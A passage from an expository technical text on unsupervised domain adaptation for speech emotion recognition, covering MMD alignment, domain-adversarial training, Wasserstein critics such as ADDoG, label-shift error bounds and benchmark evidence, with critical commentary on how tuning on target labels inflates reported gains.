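with the MMD computed on the network's representation of the clips. The developer chooses γ, which sets the strength of the alignment, and the kernel, which determines the differences that MMD can easily detect in a small sample.

The method assumes that when the two sets of representations overlap, angry source clips will overlap with angry target clips. The formula does not ensure this, because it contains no target labels. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that a network can even make the MMD zero by giving every clip the same representation. The classification loss prevents that extreme case, but source clips of one emotion can still be matched with target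 clips of another.

### What the gains are worth

In *Layer-Adapted Implicit Distribution Alignment Networks for Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition*, Zhao, Zong and colleagues (2023) compared many adaptation methods on all six source-target pairings of EMO-DB, eNTERFACE and the Chinese corpus CASIA. Each task had five emotions, so random guessing gives an unweighted average recall (UAR) of 20%. The subspace methods in the table project both corpora onto a smaller set of dimensions in which they are more alike.

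| Input and type of adaptation | Average UAR without adaptation (%) | Average UAR with adaptation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 384 acoustic features, five subspace methods | 28.1 | 36.1 to 36.3 |
| 88 acoustic features, the same five methods | 36.0 | 37.0 to 39.9 |
| Spectrograms, three networks trained with forms of MMD | 33.5 | 38.6 to 40.0 |

Replacing the 384 features with the 88 raised the score by 7.9 points without any target data, almost as much as applying the best subspace method to the 384. With the 88 features, adaptation added only one to four points. Adaptation may therefore help partly by discarding features that a developer could have left out from the start.

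Even these gains are probably too high. Each method has settings such as γ, and Zhao, Zong and colleagues searched a range of values and reported the best result, a practice they call traditional in this field. The best result must mean the best test score, because no target labels were available for choosing the settings. They tried about 40 values of the trade-off setting for the adapted networks, while the network without adaptation had no such setting. If the 40 scores differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of two points, the highest would still be about four points above their average.

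The telephone company can't choose settings this way, because it has no labels for computing the scores. Kaloga and Kodrasi chose their settings using only source data. With those settings, a domain-adversarial network lost an average of 0.1 points between English corpora and 8.2 points between languages, whereas Zhao, Zong and colleagues had gained 6.0 points with one. The two studies also used different corpora and inputs, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

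*Test Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Dong, Jia and Dang, 2026) tested 11 methods that adapt a trained model to unlabelled speech as it arrives. Before adaptation, a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on IEMOCAP recognised four emotions in RAVDESS with 37.8% accuracy. The best method raised this to 43.8% by recomputing the typical representation of each emotion from the RAVDESS clips that the model was most confident about. A method that partly relies on matching the means and standard deviations of the representations reached 40.9%.

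Six methods that push the model towards more confident predictions averaged 34.4%, worse than leaving the model unchanged. Dong and colleagues suggest that these methods fail because emotional speech is often ambiguous, so a more confident answer isn't necessarily a better one. In the other direction, from RAVDESS to IEMOCAP, the best method raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 50.2%. Without labels, a company couldn't have known which of the 11 methods to pick.

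### Two targets with the same recordings

A better algorithm can't remove this uncertainty. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben-David, Luu and colleagues constructed pairs of targets with identical unlabelled data but opposite correct labels. One of their constructions is easy to adapt to the telephone service.

In this example, loudness runs from 0 to 1, and the training clips are spread evenly over that range. Clips between 0.7 and 0.9 are angry. All others are calm, including the loudest tenth, which are recordings of people laughing. The model must again use a single cut-off and label everything above it angry. The best cut-off is 0.7, which mislabels only the laughter, an error of 10%.

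Now suppose that all of the company's calls have a loudness above 0.9. Importance weighting ignores the quieter training clips and learns from the laughter that very loud speech is calm. The results depend on what the callers are doing:

| Method | Error if the callers are laughing | Error if the callers are shouting in anger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, cut-off at 0.7 | 100% | 0% |
| Importance weighting, cut-off at 1 | 0% | 100% |

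The company's unlabelled data, a list of loudness values, is the same in both cases. Since the correct labels in one case are the opposite of those in the other, any classifier's error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so it must be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. This limit applies to every method that uses only labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

Angry shouting at a loudness that meant laughter in the training corpus can occur under covariate shift, even though it looks like concept shift. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved this by placing the source and target examples at alternating points along the scale, so that no exact value occurs in both. The probability of a label given the input then never changes, because no input has two labels to compare. Real audio is similar, since no caller will produce exactly the same waveform as an actor. Assuming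 covariate shift helps only with a further assumption, such as that similar clips have similar labels.

They also proved that covariate shift with only a small λ* or only a small divergence isn't enough for adaptation to succeed. The bound shows that a small divergence and a small λ* together are enough, but the company can measure only the divergence. In the example, listening to one call would reveal whether the callers were laughing or shouting, but another million unlabelled loudness values would not.

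## How does domain-adversarial training work, and what has it gained?

With normalisation or CORAL, a developer chooses in advance which statistics of the two corpora should match. Domain-adversarial training instead uses a domain classifier to find whatever differences remain, and trains the network to remove them. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues derived the method from the bound of Ben-David and colleagues in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015). The method reduces the source error and an estimate of the divergence together.

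Their network has three parts. An encoder converts a clip into a representation z. A label classifier predicts the emotion from z, and a domain classifier predicts from the same z whether the clip came from the source or the target. Let θ_f, θ_y and θ_d be the adjustable numbers in the encoder, the label classifier and the domain classifier. The objective is

E = L_y(θ_f, θ_y) − λ L_d(θ_f, θ_d),

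where L_y is the average label loss on source clips, and L_d is the average domain loss on source clips plus the average on target clips. The encoder and label classifier minimise E. The domain classifier maximises it, which means making its own loss L_d as small as possible. The target clips need no emotion labels because they enter only through L_d.

### One update, step by step

With a step size μ, one update changes the three parts as follows:

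θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y

θ_d ← θ_d − μ ∂L_d/∂θ_d

θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

If the minus sign before λ were a plus, this would be ordinary training on two tasks, and the encoder would learn to make the corpora easier to tell apart. To get the minus sign, developers insert a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) describes this layer, which leaves the representation unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. Standard software can handle the rest of the training.

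Suppose each clip has two features, its loudness ℓ and a hum h that is 1 on every phone call and 0 in the studio. The encoder computes z = aℓ + bh, where the weights a and b both start at 1. A batch contains an angry studio clip and an unlabelled call, both with a loudness of 1, so z is 1 for the studio clip and 2 for the call. The domain classifier estimates the probability that a clip is a call as σ(z − 1.5), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). That gives 0.38 for the studio clip and 0.62 for the call.

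The gradient of the domain loss with respect to z is the predicted probability minus the right answer, so it is 0.38 for the studio clip and 0.62 − 1 = −0.38 for the call. Multiplying by the features and adding gives the gradient for each weight:

loudness weight a: 0.38 × 1 − 0.38 × 1 = 0

hum weight b: 0.38 × 0 − 0.38 × 1 = −0.38

With μ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the reversed gradient lowers b from 1 to 0.962. The domain loss does not change a, because the two clips are equally loud. The label loss, which comes only from the studio clip, raises a. If the label classifier gives that clip a probability of σ(1) = 0.73 of being angry, a rises to 1.027. After one update, the representation depends slightly less on the hum and slightly more on loudness. If the callers had been calmer than the actors, loudness would also have helped to identify the corpus, and training could have reduced the representation's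 dependence on it too.

The weight λ sets how much the encoder gives up on the emotion task to make the corpora alike. Early in training, the domain classifier hasn't learned anything, so its gradients are mostly noise. Ganin and colleagues therefore started λ at 0 and raised it with the formula

λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1,

where p is the fraction of training completed. It reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through. They applied this λ only to the encoder. The domain classifier trained at full strength throughout, so that it could keep up.

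The method worked well on some image datasets. A network trained on handwritten digits recognised 52.3% of similar digits placed on photographic backgrounds. Adversarial training raised this to 76.7%, compared with 96.0% for a network trained on labelled images of that second kind. But when the training data were handwritten digits and the test data were photographed house numbers, adversarial training didn't improve on the ordinary network's accuracy of about 25%. Across twelve pairs of product-review datasets, Ganin and colleagues' accuracies average 76.3% with adversarial training and 76.1% without it.

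### The first large test on emotional speech

In *Domain Adversarial for Acoustic Emotion Recognition*, Abdelwahab and Busso (2018) trained networks on IEMOCAP, MSP-IMPROV or both, and tested them on 4,283 clips by 50 speakers from an early version of MSP-Podcast. They also trained the domain classifier on clips drawn from a pool of 73,209 unlabelled podcast recordings. The networks took 6,373 acoustic features per clip as input. The researchers had already normalised these features within each corpus, so any gain from adversarial training was in addition to any gain from normalisation.

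The table gives the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) for their deeper networks, averaged over 20 training runs:

| Training labels from | Arousal, ordinary | Arousal, adversarial | Valence, ordinary | Valence, adversarial | Dominance, ordinary | Dominance, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 0.452 | 0.489 | 0.198 | 0.215 | 0.393 | 0.401 |
| MSP-IMPROV | 0.267 | 0.381 | 0.122 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.456 |
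| Both | 0.386 | 0.499 | 0.201 | 0.294 | 0.418 | 0.499 |
| MSP-Podcast | 0.776 | – | 0.294 | – | 0.697 | – |

Adversarial training scored higher in all nine comparisons. On average, it raised the CCC from 0.31 to 0.38, about a quarter of the way to the 0.59 of networks trained on MSP-Podcast's own labels. With both source corpora, it matched those networks on valence, but they predicted valence poorly.

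Some of the gain came from a change in the spread of the predictions. For arousal with IEMOCAP as the source, the correlation with listeners' ratings fell slightly, from 0.515 to 0.503, and the typical error grew from 1.01 to 1.10. The CCC still rose, because it is also higher when the predictions vary as much as the ratings do. For valence with both sources, the correlation rose from 0.214 to 0.299, so the network got better at ordering the clips by valence.

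Abdelwahab and Busso used labelled podcast clips as a validation set to decide how many layers the emotion and domain tasks should share. They chose one layer for arousal, two for valence and three for dominance. The number of shared layers mattered about as much as the use of domain-adversarial training. For arousal with IEMOCAP as the source, the CCC on the validation clips was 0.365 with one shared layer and 0.296 with four. They also report that training failed to converge with certain settings.

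### Why the training can fail to converge

In adversarial training, the encoder and the domain classifier push L_d in opposite directions, so its value alone doesn't show whether the model is improving. A developer can follow ordinary training by watching the loss fall, because all parts of the network work to reduce it.

The encoder's gradients can also become too small to be useful. If the domain classifier in the example above becomes almost certain and gives the phone call a probability of 0.999, the gradient for that call is −0.001 instead of −0.38. The encoder then receives almost no information about how to bring the corpora together, just when they are furthest apart. Kaloga and Kodrasi cite these vanishing gradients as a reason for the method's convergence problems.

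The encoder can also push the domain classifier's accuracy too low. *SISER* (Choi, Kang and Kim, 2026) points out that gradient reversal penalises correct domain predictions without specifying what the predictions should be instead. A classifier that is wrong nine times in ten still has information about the domain, since reversing its answers would make it right nine times in ten. Once it does reverse them, the encoder has to change in the opposite direction, and this cycle can keep repeating.

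### ADDoG and the Wasserstein critic

In *Barking up the Right Tree*, Gideon, McInnis and Mower Provost (2019) tried Ganin and colleagues' network on emotional speech but couldn't get it to converge reliably. They replaced it with Adversarial Discriminative Domain Generalization (ADDoG). ADDoG uses unlabelled target clips, so despite its name it is domain adaptation in the sense used here.

ADDoG replaces the domain classifier with a critic, a network that outputs an unrestricted number instead of a probability. The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each corpus's representations were a pile of earth, this would be the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, counting the amount moved times the distance. It also equals

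W = max over f of [average f(target) − average f(source)],

where f can be any function whose slope never exceeds 1.

Suppose every source clip has z = 0 and every target clip has z = 5. The best critic is f(z) = z, and the distance is 5. If the encoder moves the target clips to z = 2, the distance falls to 2. A domain classifier could separate the corpora perfectly in both cases, so its error rate would stay at zero. The critic's slope is also the same in both cases, so the encoder still gets a clear gradient for moving the clips closer together.

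Each round of training alternates between the critic and the rest of the network:

1. With the encoder and emotion classifier frozen, the critic receives 32 source clips and 32 target clips. It adjusts its weights to raise its average output on the target clips and lower it on the source clips.
2. The program clips every critic weight to between −0.01 and 0.01. This limits the critic's slope, as the definition of W requires, although it means the critic measures the distance only up to a scale factor.
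3. The critic repeats these two steps until it has made five updates, so that its estimate is reasonably good before anything else depends on it.
4. With the critic frozen, the encoder takes one step to reduce the emotion loss and the estimated distance together. The emotion classifier takes one step to reduce the emotion loss.

Gideon and colleagues' method differs from the earlier one most clearly in its distance measure and its five critic updates per round. They describe their approach as the corpora "meeting in the middle" and contrast it with "unlearning" the domain, but the earlier method also uses one encoder for both corpora and can move the representations of both.

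They tested ADDoG on valence only, because preliminary experiments had shown no benefit for arousal, although Abdelwahab and Busso had found one. The model sorted clips into low, middle and high valence, so guessing gives an unweighted average recall (UAR) of 0.33. The three corpora differ in their recordings and in how often each class occurs:

| Corpus | Recordings | Speakers | Clips used | Low | Middle | High |
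|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | Laboratory | 10 | 6,816 | 47% | 24% | 29% |
| MSP-IMPROV | Laboratory | 12 | 7,852 | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| PRIORI Emotion | Personal smartphone calls | 12 | 8,685 | 32% | 55% | 13% |

PRIORI Emotion, a dataset from a study of bipolar disorder, is close to the telephone company's situation because it contains spontaneous calls sampled 8,000 times per second.

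### Significant gains, still near chance

Between the two laboratory corpora, without any target labels, ADDoG did better than an ordinary convolutional network in both directions:

| Training corpus | Test corpus | Ordinary network | ADDoG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-IMPROV | IEMOCAP | 0.439 | 0.474 |
| IEMOCAP | MSP-IMPROV | 0.432 | 0.444 |

Both gains are statistically significant. ADDoG's advantage over guessing was a third larger than the ordinary network's in the first row and about an eighth larger in the second. Even ADDoG misclassified more than half of the clips in an average class, which is too many for a service that acts on each caller's emotion.

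The researchers trained every model 50 times, so even a small difference is statistically significant if it recurs from run to run. The repeats rule out a lucky starting point. They are much weaker evidence that the gain would appear on other corpora, because all 50 runs used the same two corpora and 22 speakers. ADDoG also trained on the test clips, without their labels, so the scores don't measure how well it would do on calls that arrive after training.

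ADDoG's results also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.009 on IEMOCAP compared with 0.022 for the ordinary network. This consistency is useful because a company would normally train a model only once or a few times.

### Adding labels from laboratory speech and phone calls

Gideon and colleagues then added between 200 and 3,200 labelled target clips. Between the two laboratory corpora, ADDoG stayed ahead at every size, but its lead shrank as the number of labels grew. When they trained on laboratory speech and tested on phone calls, ADDoG was significantly ahead with up to 800 labelled calls. In this range, using ADDoG helped about as much as doubling the number of labelled calls. The advantage disappeared with more labels. ADDoG did significantly worse than a network trained on the calls alone when IEMOCAP was the source and there were 3,200 labelled calls.

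Simply pooling the laboratory clips with the labelled calls gave the worst results. The pooled network did worse than one trained on only the few labelled calls, so adding the laboratory data hurt performance. Pooling had worked reasonably well between the two laboratory corpora, though.

Part of ADDoG's advantage over pooling may come from how it sampled the data rather than from the critic. Of the 200 labelled calls, 160 were used for training and 40 for validation. When pooled with IEMOCAP, those 160 calls are about 2% of the clips. ADDoG drew equal numbers of labelled laboratory clips and labelled calls in each round, so the calls had far more influence on training. A pooled network with the same weighting would have been a fairer comparison.

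For more than two corpora, the researchers built a multiclass version, MADDoG. Its critic has one output per corpus, which estimates the distance between that corpus and all the others combined. The encoder reduces all of these distances, whereas ADDoG treats several source corpora as one and ignores the differences between them. The researchers had to multiply the critic's part of the loss by 0.1 to make training converge.

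With IEMOCAP and MSP-IMPROV as sources and phone calls as the target, MADDoG did best whenever some labelled calls were available, but ADDoG did significantly better when there were none. Wilf and Provost later tested the original domain-adversarial network and MADDoG on types of noise that were missing from training. Across three corpora and three mixtures of noise, the domain-adversarial network gained an average of 1.2 points of UAR over an ordinary network, and MADDoG gained 1.6.

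### Choosing settings without target labels

The method is sensitive to λ, the network's size and when training stops, all of which researchers have to choose. Source accuracy is a poor guide to these choices. On one set of office photographs, Ganin and colleagues saw target accuracy decline slightly while source accuracy was still improving.

The product-review experiments used a procedure called reverse validation to choose settings. It adapts a model from source to target, labels the target examples with that model, and trains a second model in the opposite direction, from those labels back to the source. It then selects the settings that give the second model the lowest error on the real source labels. But the procedure never uses a true target label, so a model that confuses two emotions in the target could make the same confusion on the way back to the source and still score well.

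Gideon and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing most settings in advance, based on earlier work, so their modest gains are more credible than larger gains from studies that tuned on target labels. *Acoustic domain shift in spoken language identification* (2026) makes the choice of labels visible by reporting results separately for models chosen on source data and models chosen on target labels.

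The comparison model matters just as much, because a gain over a poorly tuned network may only make up for the poor tuning. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat prominent domain generalisation methods on several benchmarks.

### Adversarial results from 2026

Choi and colleagues applied adversarial training within IEMOCAP, treating each speaker as a domain. A pretrained wav2vec 2.0 network scored 56.5% on new speakers, and gradient reversal raised this only to 57.0%. Their own method scored 60.6%. It trains the encoder to make the speaker classifier give every speaker the same probability, so the encoder is no longer rewarded for making the classifier confidently wrong.

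That larger gain is doubtful because the paper reports a mean of 62.7% for the new method over ten validation runs, but the ten scores it lists average 59.6%. The mean without adversarial training was 59.2%.

Kaloga and Kodrasi, who tuned on source data only, made a stricter comparison across corpora. They fed the output of HuBERT, a large pretrained speech model that they left unchanged, into a small trainable network. They compared three adversarial methods with the same network trained only on the source. The original domain-adversarial network is DANN. In CDAN, the domain classifier also receives the emotion predictions, so it can compare clips with similar predicted emotions. DALN has no separate domain classifier. The table shows the average change in UAR, in points:

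| Method | Six English pairs | Twelve pairs in different languages | Added noise, seven corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | −0.1 | −8.2 | −1.2 |
| CDAN | +2.1 | −0.2 | +2.0 |
| DALN | +7.3 | +5.0 | +4.0 |

DANN's results varied more than its averages suggest. It gained 12.1 points from Italian to English and lost 25.6 from French to German. Its only adaptation setting was how quickly λ rose, and no option turned adaptation off, so the selection procedure couldn't select the ordinary network even when that would have been better.

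DALN compares the emotion predictions for a batch of source clips with those for a batch of target clips. It arranges each batch's predicted probabilities in a matrix and calculates the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. The norm is high when the predictions are confident and varied. For ten clips and two emotions, it is 4.5 if the model confidently labels five clips as each emotion, 3.2 if it confidently gives all ten the same label, and 2.2 if it gives both emotions a probability of 0.5 for every clip. Training adjusts the encoder to shrink the difference between the source and target norms, and the emotion classifier to widen it.

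This may work well partly because the test corpora contain fairly similar numbers of examples of each emotion. If the model confidently labels nine calls calm and one angry, its predictions have a nuclear norm of 4.0, lower than for an even split. On the telephone line, DALN might therefore push the model to label calm customers angry. Kaloga and Kodrasi didn't deliberately test a target with such uneven classes.

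Their ordinary network was also weak on MSP-Podcast. Trained and tested on that corpus, it recognised four emotions with a UAR of 37.4%, while Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues' best model reached 60.9% on a different version of the corpus. DALN's 14.4-point gain in transfer from MSP-Podcast to IEMOCAP therefore started from a model that had learned little. With MSP-Podcast as the target, the only natural speech in the comparison, DALN lost 0.3 points when trained on CREMA-D and gained 1.2 when trained on IEMOCAP.

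## Why can making two datasets look alike raise the error?

Domain-adversarial training rewards an encoder for making source and target clips indistinguishable. The encoder can do this by matching angry clips from one corpus with calm clips from the other. The target error then rises, even though the source error and the measured distance between the corpora both fall.

### A perfect match with the labels reversed

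Zhao and colleagues built a small example of this failure, retold here with emotions as the labels. Each clip has a single feature x. In the source, x is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and clips above −1/2 are angry. In the target, x is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and clips below 3/2 are angry. The rule "angry if x is between −1/2 and 3/2" correctly labels every clip in both datasets.

Now suppose an encoder moves the two datasets together:

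z = x + 1 for source clips, z = x − 1 for target clips.

Both datasets are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can do better than guessing, and the MMD and the Wasserstein distance are both zero. But angry source clips have z above 1/2, while angry target clips have z below 1/2. Whatever answer a classifier gives at some value of z, it is right for one dataset and wrong for the other. For every classifier h,

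ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) = 1.

A classifier that makes no mistakes on the source is therefore wrong about every target clip.

The upper bound of Ben-David and colleagues still holds here because its last term, λ*, has increased. The best single classifier made no errors on the original feature, so λ* was 0, but on the new representation λ* is 1. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that researchers often treat λ* as a constant and ignore it, although it depends on the representation. Adversarial training lowers the other two terms, which a developer can measure, but it may raise λ*, which nobody can measure without target labels.

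An encoder that used z = 2 − x for the target clips would have worked perfectly. The clips would still cover the range from 0 to 1, but the angry ones would lie above 1/2, as in the source. Both encoders allow zero source error and leave zero distance between the datasets, so the training objective does not favor the better one. The example proves that such a failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often real networks learn the wrong match.

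### When the proportions of emotions differ

In that example, half of the clips in each dataset are angry. If the proportions differ, perfect alignment causes errors whichever encoder the network learns.

Suppose half of the telephone company's training clips are angry, but only a tenth of its calls are. If the representations have the same distribution in both datasets, a classifier must label the same share of each dataset angry. A classifier that is right about every training clip will then label half of the calls angry, so it will wrongly label at least 40% of all calls.

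The argument extends to any number of classes. The total variation distance between two sets of class proportions p and q is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|,

which is the smallest share of labels you would have to change to turn one set of proportions into the other. Let r be the proportions in which the classifier predicts each class. Perfect alignment makes r the same in both datasets. A classifier's error rate is at least the distance between its predicted proportions and the true ones, so ε_S ≥ TV(r, p_S) and ε_T ≥ TV(r, p_T). Going from p_S to p_T by way of r can't be shorter than going directly, and therefore

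ε_S + ε_T ≥ TV(p_S, p_T).

The valence labels that Gideon and colleagues used for ADDoG give a realistic case:

| Valence | IEMOCAP clips | Share | PRIORI Emotion clips | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,181 | 0.467 | 2,809 | 0.323 |
| Middle | 1,641 | 0.241 | 4,779 | 0.550 |
| High | 1,994 | 0.293 | 1,097 | 0.126 |

The distance is ½(0.144 + 0.309 + 0.167) = 0.31. A perfectly aligned model that made no mistakes on IEMOCAP would get at least 31% of the phone calls wrong.

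This limit applies to the error rate, not to unweighted average recall (UAR). The same model could recognise every low and high call and 44% (0.241/0.550) of the middle ones. Its UAR would then be 81%, although its accuracy couldn't exceed 69%.

Incomplete alignment lowers the limit. If the two sets of representations differ by a total variation distance t, the errors must add up to at least 0.31 − t. With equal numbers of clips from each corpus, the best possible domain classifier has an error rate of (1 − t)/2. If that classifier is wrong 40% of the time, t is 0.2 and the limit is 0.11.

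Today's emotion models make so many other mistakes that the limit may not constrain them yet, though it would matter more for an accurate model. For IEMOCAP and MSP-IMPROV the distance is 0.19, and ADDoG's UAR was below 0.48 on both corpora, so its errors were far above the minimum.

Zhao and colleagues had proved a limit of the same kind with a different distance. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, the Jensen-Shannon distance is

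d_JS(P, Q) = √[½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)],

where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P/M). The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Let d_Y be the distance between the two label distributions and d_Z the distance between the two distributions of representations. If d_Y is at least d_Z, then

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)².

The proof is similar. The classifier computes its predictions from the representation, so the predicted labels can't differ between datasets by more than d_Z. Within each dataset, the distance between predicted and true labels is at most the square root of the error rate. Adding these distances gives d_Y ≤ d_Z + √ε_S + √ε_T, and the limit follows.

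For IEMOCAP and PRIORI Emotion, d_Y is 0.28, so with perfect alignment this version only requires the errors to add up to at least 0.04. In the example with reversed labels, the two datasets have equal label proportions, so both limits are zero even though the errors add up to 1. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their own bound has this weakness.

However, the conclusion that better alignment and a lower source error "will only increase the target error" when the label distributions differ significantly is too strong. The theorem sets a minimum for the sum of the source and target errors, so a model whose total error is well above that minimum can still improve through alignment.

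Arjovsky and colleagues describe a case with two classes, in which one class makes up half of the source and nine tenths of the target. If alignment makes a classifier predict each class half of the time on the target, its accuracy there must be between 40% and 60%, not at most 20% as they write. Their conclusion that alignment can raise the error still holds, because in their example a model trained only on the source would have generalised to the target.

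### Accuracy that peaks early

Zhao and colleagues also looked for the effect in real training runs. They trained Ganin and colleagues' adversarial network to recognise digits, using two collections of handwritten digits (MNIST and USPS) and one of photographed house numbers (SVHN). In four source–target pairs, accuracy on the target rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source kept rising.

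The mix of digits differs between the three collections, so the decline is consistent with the theory. But mismatched classes, such as 4s aligned with 9s, could produce the same curve, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

### Matching each class separately

An obvious response is to match angry clips with angry clips and calm clips with calm ones, and to let the proportions differ. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, formalised this idea. A representation z satisfies generalised label shift if

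P_S(z | y) = P_T(z | y) for every label y.

Ordinary label shift requires the recordings themselves to satisfy this condition, which is implausible for corpora made with different microphones. The generalised version requires only the representation to satisfy it, so an encoder can first remove the effect of the microphone. When the condition holds, the source and target error rates add up to at most twice the source error rate on the worst class. A classifier that recognises every emotion well in the source will then also do well on the target, whatever the proportions of emotions there.

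Without target labels, a developer can't match the classes directly. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead give each source clip the weight

w_y = P_T(y) / P_S(y)

and match the target to the weighted source. With half of the training clips angry and a tenth of the calls, the weights are 0.2 for angry clips and 1.8 for calm ones, so alignment no longer forces the model to label half of the calls angry. They estimate the weights from the confusion matrix, as in the correction for label shift, but use constrained least squares to make the result more stable.

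The weight estimate is reliable only if generalised label shift already holds, which training is supposed to bring about. Matching the weighted datasets also doesn't guarantee that the classes match. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the classes will match if each one occupies its own region of the representation, and the same region in both datasets. The example with reversed labels violates this condition. A classifier that is perfect on the source predicts "angry" for half of each dataset, so both estimated weights are 1. The weighted distributions match exactly, but every target prediction is wrong.

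*When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (Luo and Ren, 2024) proved that matching each class across two datasets conflicts with matching the datasets as a whole when their class proportions differ. Suppose angry clips have the same distribution of representations, A, in both datasets, and calm clips have the same distribution, C. The company's training corpus then has the distribution 0.5A + 0.5C, and its calls have 0.1A + 0.9C. The difference is 0.4(A − C), which disappears only if angry and calm clips have the same distribution of representations. A developer who penalises both kinds of mismatch therefore encourages the encoder to erase the difference between angry and calm clips.

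They also proved that no encoder can fully correct for different label proportions, because an encoder changes the inputs but not how common each emotion is. If the classes match and the weights are exact, the weighted source error equals the target error. Checking either condition requires target labels, so the company couldn't tell whether it had met either one.

Class-by-class matching can also remove useful information. Arjovsky and colleagues considered covariate shift with some random errors in the labels, where a rule based on the original inputs already works in both datasets. A change in P(x) usually changes P(x | y) too, so class-by-class matching almost always rules out using those inputs as the representation. For example, if the callers are older than the actors, angry callers will be older than angry actors too. Exact matching would then remove age from the representation, even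 if knowing a speaker's age helped the model interpret their pitch. Arjovsky and colleagues' own method needs several labelled training datasets and looks for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in all of them.

A developer can also leave the representation alone and adapt the classifier. Imani, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do this in *Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution Shift*. Labels often vary mainly along the few directions in which the data vary most, so their method penalises a classifier if its predictions on the target dataset vary along other directions. In tests on distinguishing two digits, using MNIST and USPS, the method was robust when one dataset had far more examples of one digit than the other, but a domain-adversarial network wasn't.

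Their assumption fits some datasets better than others. In seven of the ten datasets they examined, fewer than ten directions captured nearly all of the label variation that the features could explain. Capturing as much took 231 directions for the English film subtitles from XED, the emotion dataset that Öhman and Koufakou used.

### Adaptation compared with ordinary training

The theory explains how adaptation can fail, but measuring how often it does requires tests on many datasets. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets with realistic shifts, such as tissue slides from new hospitals and reviews by new customers. They tested methods that align representations, train on the model's own predictions (self-training) or pretrain on unlabelled data.

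Many of these methods did no better than ordinary training on the labelled data. The only clear successes were in detecting tumours and classifying land use from satellite images. The successful methods relied heavily on altered copies of the images, and comparable techniques are less developed for text and molecules.

Most benchmarks before 2023 had similar label proportions in source and target, so they hid the problem that Zhao and colleagues described. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) deliberately varied the target proportions. They created 560 source–target pairs from 14 datasets of images, text and tables, and trained more than 30,000 models to compare 13 adaptation methods. The methods often beat source-only training when the proportions stayed the same, but tended to do worse than it when the proportions changed severely. This happened with self-training and methods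 that adjust an already trained model, as well as with adversarial training.

The weighted form of adversarial training that Tachet des Combes and colleagues had designed for such cases often failed to beat source-only training as well. Garg and colleagues got better results by adding two simple corrections to existing methods:

1. Before each pass through the data, they sample equal numbers of source clips from each class. They also sample equal numbers of target clips from each class that the current model predicts.
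2. After training, they estimate the real target proportions and adjust the classifier's probabilities to match.

The first correction makes the proportions roughly equal during training, which removes much of the conflict between aligning the datasets and aligning the classes. Together, the corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points when the proportions changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when the proportions stayed the same. The corrections still depend on the model's predictions for the target, so a model that confuses two classes will also balance them wrongly.

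Better pretrained models and more varied training data have since strengthened the competition from source-only training. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, tested this on images of streets, where a model has to classify every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. All of their models started from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model. The target was Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes. The scores measure how well the predicted and true regions overlap, averaged over the classes, and a model trained on all the target's labels scores about 85:

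| Labelled training images | Source-only training | With adaptation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synthetic dataset | 71.8 | 79.8 | +8.0 |
| Three synthetic datasets | 79.7 | 81.5 | +1.8 |
| One real dataset | 77.7 | 80.3 | +2.6 |
| Three real datasets | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 |

Adaptation helped most when the labelled data were narrow or artificial. It also protected against a poor choice of training data. When Englert and colleagues replaced one of the three synthetic datasets with another, the source-only score fell by 3.8 points and the adapted score by only 0.7. But extra unlabelled images didn't help. Adding more from Cityscapes itself changed the score from 79.8 to 79.5.

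This test shows that an adaptation method's gain over an ordinary model trained on a single source dataset can disappear once the ordinary model has better data. But the results cover only one method and one target. The method uses self-training and no domain classifier, so the results aren't evidence about adversarial alignment in particular.

### How target labels inflate the results

Garg and colleagues note that many researchers use accuracy on labelled target data to choose a method's settings, such as when to stop training. In the digit experiments, a researcher with these labels could stop at the early peak, while a company without them would train past it.

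Suppose alignment raises accuracy by 5 points on half of all targets and lowers it by 5 points on the rest. A company that can't tell which targets will benefit gains nothing on average. A researcher with target labels can use strong alignment where it helps and almost none where it hurts, and will report an average gain of about 2.5 points.

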